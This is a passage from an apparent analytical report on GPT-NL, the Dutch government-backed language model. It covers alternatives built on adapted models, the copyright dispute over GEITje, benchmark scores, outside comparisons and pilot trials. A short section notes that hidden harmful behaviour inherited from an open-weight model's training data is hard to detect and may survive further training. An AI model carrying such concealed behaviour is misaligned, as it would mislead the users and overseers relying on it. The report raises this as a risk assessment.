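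GPT-NL's Dutch text would have been enough for such a project. In Poro 2's proportions, GPT-NL's 61 billion Dutch tokens would make up 30% of a mix of about 200 billion. Training a 70B model on that mix would take about 8.5 × 10²² operations, just over a quarter of what GPT-NL used. But the publishers agreed to supply text for GPT-NL, so TNO would have to ask them again before using it in somebody else's model. Using that model's weights as a starting point would also break the permission-only rule.

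### GEITje and Vlam

The Netherlands had an adapted model before GPT-NL. Edwin Rijgersberg, who works at the NFI, made GEITje-7B as a hobby project. He took Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and trained it further on ten billion tokens of Dutch, as he explains in *Llama's en geitjes*. By the same estimate, this further training took about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/700 of the number used to pre-train GPT-NL.

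Rijgersberg withdrew GEITje in January 2025. In a notice on Hugging Face's *GEITje-7B-chat* page, he said he had deleted the weights at the "pressing request" of BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy foundation. *LLM Taken Down in Netherlands Due to Training on Copyrighted Materials* (Apostol, 2025) reported that the dispute was over a dataset called Gigacorpus. BREIN objected that the training data included tens of thousands of Dutch books from the pirate library Library Genesis and articles copied from news sites. Rijgersberg argued that the law allows text mining for scientific research. BREIN answered that he had also offered the model for commercial use, and that even researchers need lawful access to their sources. A week later, the maker of a second Dutch model based on Mistral 7B took it offline after BREIN asked where its data came from and made clear that it would otherwise sue.

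No court ruled on either model. BREIN's complaint against GEITje concerned the Dutch text that Rijgersberg had added and did not mention Mistral's own training data. That data could hardly have been a target, because nobody outside Mistral knows what it contains. Mistral documents none of it, according to the *Geitje* entry in the OSAI Index, a public index of how open AI models are. GEITje failed because of one dataset, and a new Dutch adaptation could use lawful text instead. GPT-NL's public corpus alone has more than three times as much Dutch as GEITje used.

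The Dutch central government's chat tool, Vlam, involves even less training. SSC-ICT, an IT service provider for several ministries, developed Vlam (short for "safe local AI models" in Dutch) with the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. SSC-ICT's *Overzicht vlam.ai* (2025) states that the team does not build or retrain models. At the time, Vlam ran Mistral Medium 3.1 for chat and WhisperX for transcribing speech, on the government's own chips in The Hague. The team promised that it could replace either model without changing how other software connects to Vlam. Vlam gave the government control over its data and servers, but it still depended on a commercial supplier for the chat model because Mistral did not offer Medium 3.1 as a free download.

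Eight ministries with about 26,500 civil servants had signed up for Vlam by November 2025, according to Digital Government's *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot* (2025). *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) reported that 285 surveyed users gave it an average satisfaction score of 7.1, and 77% said it saved them noticeable time. SSC-ICT designed the tool for confidential material too, but Monterie wrote that users were not yet entering any. A wider rollout was due in the second half of 2026.

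The Dutch Ministry of Defence has isolated its tool, DefGPT, even more by running it on internal servers with no internet connection. DefGPT uses GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The ministry does not train the model further but links it to internal documents. So for much office work, GPT-NL has to compete with models that the state can use without retraining them.

### Objections to relying on other people's models

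Copyright and privacy are harder to check in an adapted model, because the developer knows only the text it added. OpenAI has not named the data sources for the model DefGPT is built on, and Meta has not published Llama's training data. A state concerned about this can start from Apertus or Prelude, whose training data outsiders can examine. The result would probably be less capable, since van der Weide and colleagues judge that fully open models still lag behind the best open-weight ones. Both models would also fail GPT-NL's permission-only rule because they rely on web text.

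Licence terms are easier to deal with. Meta's Llama licence sets conditions such as a limit on the number of users. Zosa and colleagues point out that such licences can also restrict what people do with a model's answers, which matters when those answers become training examples. A developer can avoid these conditions by choosing a model under Apache 2.0, such as Mistral 7B, and checking the licence of any model used to generate training examples.

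Hidden behaviour is the hardest problem. Van der Weide and colleagues warn that harmful influences from training data are hard to recognise afterwards, partly because researchers and regulators do not know exactly what to look for. Further training is not certain to remove them. The Finnish team chose its training mix to preserve what Llama had already learned, so unwanted behaviour could survive along with the useful skills. Running a model offline, as the Defence Ministry does, keeps it from sending data out but not from giving misleading answers. GPT-NL has an advantage here because its team can trace its sources, although knowing the sources does not by itself show how a model will behave.

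Adaptation also works only if developers keep releasing good models. Van der Weide and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that American developers made 39% of the language models released since 2025, Chinese developers 37% and European developers 8%. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, existing copies would slowly fall behind. But Schwartz notes in *The Netherlands' ambitious homegrown AI model enters the real world* that GPT-NL would also fall behind without sustained funding and political support.

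OpenEuroLLM offers some protection against such a stop, because it keeps people in Europe who can train a base model. Its partners intend Prelude as a starting point for others, and a Dutch team could train it further on Dutch text, much as the Finns did with Llama. Using 61 billion Dutch tokens and Poro 2's data proportions, this further training would take about 1.1 × 10²² operations, or less than 4% of what GPT-NL used. It is uncertain whether the result would match an adapted Llama, since the models with the strongest English did best in the Finnish trials.

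## What the tests and pilots show

IO+ presented Saskia Lensink's April talk as a case for "good enough" AI. By that standard, GPT-NL does not have to match the best models, as long as it can reliably summarise and simplify text and answer questions on an organisation's own servers. The main public evidence of whether it can is in TNO's own training document of December 2025. Most of that evidence is discouraging, but much of it concerns the base model, and users will work with an instruction-tuned version.

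### How EuroEval scores work

EuroEval puts solved examples before each question and lets a base model continue the pattern. The Dutch book-review test uses twelve examples. EuroEval runs every test ten times on resampled questions and reports the average with a 95% confidence interval, which helps show whether a gap between two models could be luck.

The scores are easy to misread because they use different scales. Where a model has to choose between fixed answers, EuroEval uses the Matthews correlation coefficient. A score of 100 means every answer is right, 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. If a test has k equally common answers and the model picks each of them equally often, the score works out to

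100 × (share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

GPT-NL scored 2 on the Dutch knowledge test, which has four options per question. The score is adjusted for guessing, so a 2 means that about 26.5% of its answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues put percent signs after these scores, so a reader could easily mistake the result for 2% correct, which would be far worse than guessing.

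Summaries get a different kind of score, BERTScore. A second language model converts the words of the summary and of a reference summary into numbers that capture some of their meaning, and the score measures how closely the two match. Any two Dutch texts match to some extent, so even a poor summary scores well above zero. In his analysis for Open Future, Paul Keller puts the practical floor at around 61, the score of a small model that cannot summarise Dutch well.

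### TNO's results for the base model

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues reported these scores:

| Task | Dutch | English | What the Dutch score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 90 | 58 | Strong |
| Reading comprehension | 51 | 66 | About half the answers match the reference |
| Finding names in a text | 36 | 38 | Weak |
| Grammatical acceptability | 19 | 17 | About 60% correct; guessing gives 50% |
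| Knowledge | 2 | 10 | About 26.5% correct; guessing gives 25% |
| Common-sense reasoning | −2 | 3 | Chance |
| Summarisation | 61 | 67 | At the practical floor |

The English tests are not all versions of the Dutch ones, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

Reading comprehension and summarisation matter most for GPT-NL's intended uses. TNO calls the summarisation scores acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with a floor of 61. EuroEval had no Dutch test for simplifying texts, although TNO was developing one. The knowledge score matters less because GPT-NL is supposed to work from documents the user supplies. But the grammar score suggests that the model can barely tell a correct Dutch sentence from an incorrect one, which would make it a poor choice for almost any office task.

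The format of the tests may explain part of this. TNO calls the grammar test problematic because the model has to answer with just a letter, and it mentions that the knowledge test requires this too. During pre-training, the team also ran some tests that instead check which full answer the model assigns the highest probability. On the English questions in these tests, GPT-NL got about 60% of the easy science questions right, 40% of the hard ones and 80% of those about everyday physical situations. Guessing would give roughly 25%, 25% and 50%. So the model had learned more in English than its EuroEval scores indicate.

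That explanation fits the Dutch results less well. The team also ran a Dutch common-sense test without answer letters, and GPT-NL stayed near chance throughout training. The questions were machine-translated from English, and bad translations may explain part of the low score, but probably not all of it.

### Longer documents

The team also tested how well GPT-NL handles long texts, after extending the amount it can process from 4,096 tokens to about 16,000. It used a set of tasks called RULER, in which a model has to find facts planted in irrelevant text, keep track of linked pieces of information and answer questions from documents. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues compared GPT-NL with Llama 3.1:

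| Task | GPT-NL, 4,096 tokens | Llama 3.1, 4,096 tokens | GPT-NL, 16,384 tokens | Llama 3.1, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 80 | 95 | 70 | 92 |
| Questions answered from documents (SQuAD) | 52 | 77 | 42 | 71 |
| Questions that combine documents (HotpotQA) | 41 | 65 | 35 | 58 |
| Finding several planted values | 66 | 99 | 48 | 99 |

GPT-NL nearly always found a single planted fact in the two easiest versions of that task. It had far more trouble with questions, although answering questions from documents is one of its three main purposes. The gap was already 25 points at 4,096 tokens, the length the model was built for, so the extension cannot be the main cause. The team judged its long-text performance far below that of "even smaller models from a couple of years ago".

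The test used weights from after the second pass over the data, so the third pass and the final annealing may have improved the model. The tasks are also in English, so they provide little evidence of how well GPT-NL handles Dutch, but there is no obvious reason why it would find facts more reliably in a Dutch document.

### What instruction tuning changed

The document with the base-model scores also reports mixed early results for GPT-NL after instruction tuning, again with weights from the second pass. Keller, however, treats instruction tuning as a step the model had yet to go through.

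The team's internal test used requests set aside from the collections that supplied its tuning examples. Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Tuning greatly improved GPT-NL's answers on every type of task. OLMo 2 32B, which was trained on about six times as many tokens, did only marginally better than GPT-NL after tuning on the same examples. That is a good result for a project with GPT-NL's budget, but both models were tested on the kinds of request they had been tuned on.

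On EuroEval, which takes its questions from other sources, the tuned GPT-NL did badly on many tasks, especially knowledge and reasoning. Models that ranked high on the internal test often ranked low on EuroEval, and vice versa. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues concluded that their tuning examples might be too narrow or not good enough. They also got noticeably different results when they tried to reproduce the published tuning of OLMo 2, so the tuning set-up itself may have been faulty. If so, fixing it could improve GPT-NL without further pre-training.

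Tuning might also raise the model's multiple-choice scores by teaching it to answer reliably with a letter, but it is less likely to add missing knowledge. NARRATE, a European research project that tested models on Dutch and Belgian topics, found that instruction tuning made almost no difference to knowledge scores and that the pre-training text mattered most.

These mixed results make the project's public claims hard to assess. In TNO's February report, Lensink says that GPT-NL summarises better than "ChatGPT-3", but no product had that name. It could mean GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and was not built to follow instructions, or GPT-3.5, the much more useful model that ChatGPT started with in 2022. Beating GPT-3 at summarising would be a modest achievement by 2026, while beating GPT-3.5 would mean the project had reached its own target on one of its main tasks.

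The March slides from GPT-NL (2026) make the narrower claim that the model summarises better than OLMo 2. This is plausible, since the two models were close overall in the internal test and GPT-NL could well have been ahead on one type of task. An independent test of the tuned model on Dutch summaries would be better evidence.

TNO also has reservations about EuroEval. Frank Brinkkemper says in the February report that the team corrects EuroEval results for Dutch, and Computer Weekly reports that it does this where a test is not fully calibrated for the language. That is reasonable if, for instance, a translated question no longer makes sense. But the same correction has to apply to every model in a comparison, because a bad question can lower the scores of all of them.

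### Rijgersberg's comparison

In June 2026, Edwin Rijgersberg compared TNO's published scores for GPT-NL with those of three other models. He had led the forensic institute's part of the project until September 2025.

Rijgersberg compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which the project itself had used as reference points, and with Mistral Small 3.2, a more recent European open-weight model. According to Keller's summary, the tests covered knowledge, summarisation, reading comprehension and grammar, and at least two of the three models beat GPT-NL in each area, although none of the three was built specifically for Dutch.

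The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-NL because its scores were for a base model, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral Small 3.2 had been instruction-tuned. Results for Mistral's models also vary a lot between tests. NARRATE found that Mistral Small 3.1, the version just before the one Rijgersberg used, performed close to random on Dutch, and advised its partners to avoid it altogether. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma performed best in NARRATE's tests.

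### Whether the data rule explains the scores

Keller wanted to know how much of GPT-NL's weakness came from its permission-only rule, so he added Apertus, which follows the looser opt-out rule. He chose the 8B base model, which avoids comparing a tuned model with an untuned one. Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four tests. On the knowledge test it scored 41.46, about the same as GPT-3.5. By the formula above, that is roughly 56% correct, compared with 26.5% for GPT-NL.

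This result also weakens the explanation based on the letter format. Apertus 8B, another base model, had to answer in the same way and learned the format from the examples.

Keller points out that Apertus 8B is less than a third of GPT-NL's size, so size cannot explain its lead. But by the same estimate as before, training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 2.4 times GPT-NL's total. The two projects also used different data mixes and training methods, so the comparison does not quite support Keller's conclusion that the data rule is "holding the model back".

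A looser rule could have given GPT-NL more varied text and less repetition of the same Dutch sources, but it would not have given the model as much training as Apertus. Training GPT-NL's 26B parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus used, would have kept its 88 chips running continuously for about two years.

A shortage of Dutch text cannot fully explain the low scores either. GPT-NL processed more than a trillion tokens of English and still scored only 10 on knowledge and 3 on common-sense reasoning in English. The permission-only rule also applied to English text, so these scores are consistent with Keller's view that the text lacked variety. Too little training or a flaw in the method could also explain them.

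Privacy measures may have played a part. The team told Privacy First that it built filters to decide what information about public figures could stay in the training data, and that filters were sometimes too strict and removed text by accident. A model trained on fewer names and facts about people could do worse at finding names and answering factual questions. No published results measure how large this effect was in GPT-NL.

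A small experiment could separate the effect of the data rule from other causes of the gap with Apertus. Researchers could train two models, one on permission-only text and one on web text without the sites that opted out. If each had 2B parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, like OpenEuroLLM's small reference models, each run would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or around €2,500 in computing at the rates assumed earlier. Both models would probably be too weak for exam questions, but researchers could compare how well they predict unseen Dutch text. The data rule probably accounts for some of the gap, but there is no good estimate yet of how much.

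### What the pilots can show

A model that does badly on general tests can still be useful for a narrow job, and the pilots are meant to find out whether GPT-NL is. According to Computer Weekly, a TNO team installs GPT-NL on the customer's own servers, tests it for three to six months and then adapts it to specific uses. Customers pay for staff hours and a licence, plus an optional community fee. TNO had not yet set a price for the wider market.

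GPT-NL faces strong competition even in Dutch. According to The Low Countries, Lensink and Tanguy Coenen of the Flemish research institute imec told the Taalunie, the Dutch-Flemish language organisation, that most large language models already understand and write Dutch quite well. A pilot therefore proves little if it only shows that GPT-NL can write decent Dutch. It needs to show that GPT-NL does the job about as well as an open-weight model on the same servers, or that the known origin of its data makes up for weaker performance.

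Two of the first five pilots compare GPT-NL with models already in use. One is on the Overheid.nl assistant for government information, and the other is on forensic classification. Classification may suit GPT-NL fairly well, because its one strong EuroEval result was for sorting book reviews into categories.

The other pilots are harder to judge from the outside. Gem, the municipal chatbot, has to answer residents' questions correctly, and a useful measure would be how often staff still have to step in. The work with Gem was a feasibility study, although the title of HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026) sounds like a launch. The pilot with HIP, the letter-writing aid, tests simplification, the one main task that EuroEval did not cover in Dutch. A good trial would check whether people understand the simplified letters better and whether the letters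 keep their original meaning.

The first studies began in late February and should have ended between late May and late August. In June, Keller wrote that nobody with access to GPT-NL had described its performance on the record. The team gave no pilot results in its September interview with Privacy First.

Two more trials followed those of the first group. In June, the KB began studying a search assistant for the copyright-free texts in Delpher, its online collection of old books, newspapers and magazines, and planned to finish in mid-November. If the study includes texts that the KB supplied for training, GPT-NL may do better on them than on documents outside its training data. DPG Media's newsroom trial could have a similar problem if journalists use GPT-NL on archive articles that DPG supplied for training.

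All of these testers have a connection to the project. The Ministry of the Interior pays for the trials with Gem, HIP and the Overheid.nl assistant. TNO and the forensic institute are building the model. The KB sits on its Content Board, and DPG Media stands to receive a share of the revenue. They may well report honestly, and they know details of their own work that benchmarks don't cover. But it would be much stronger evidence that users benefit from GPT-NL if a customer with no stake in it chose it over a free open-weight model after trying both.
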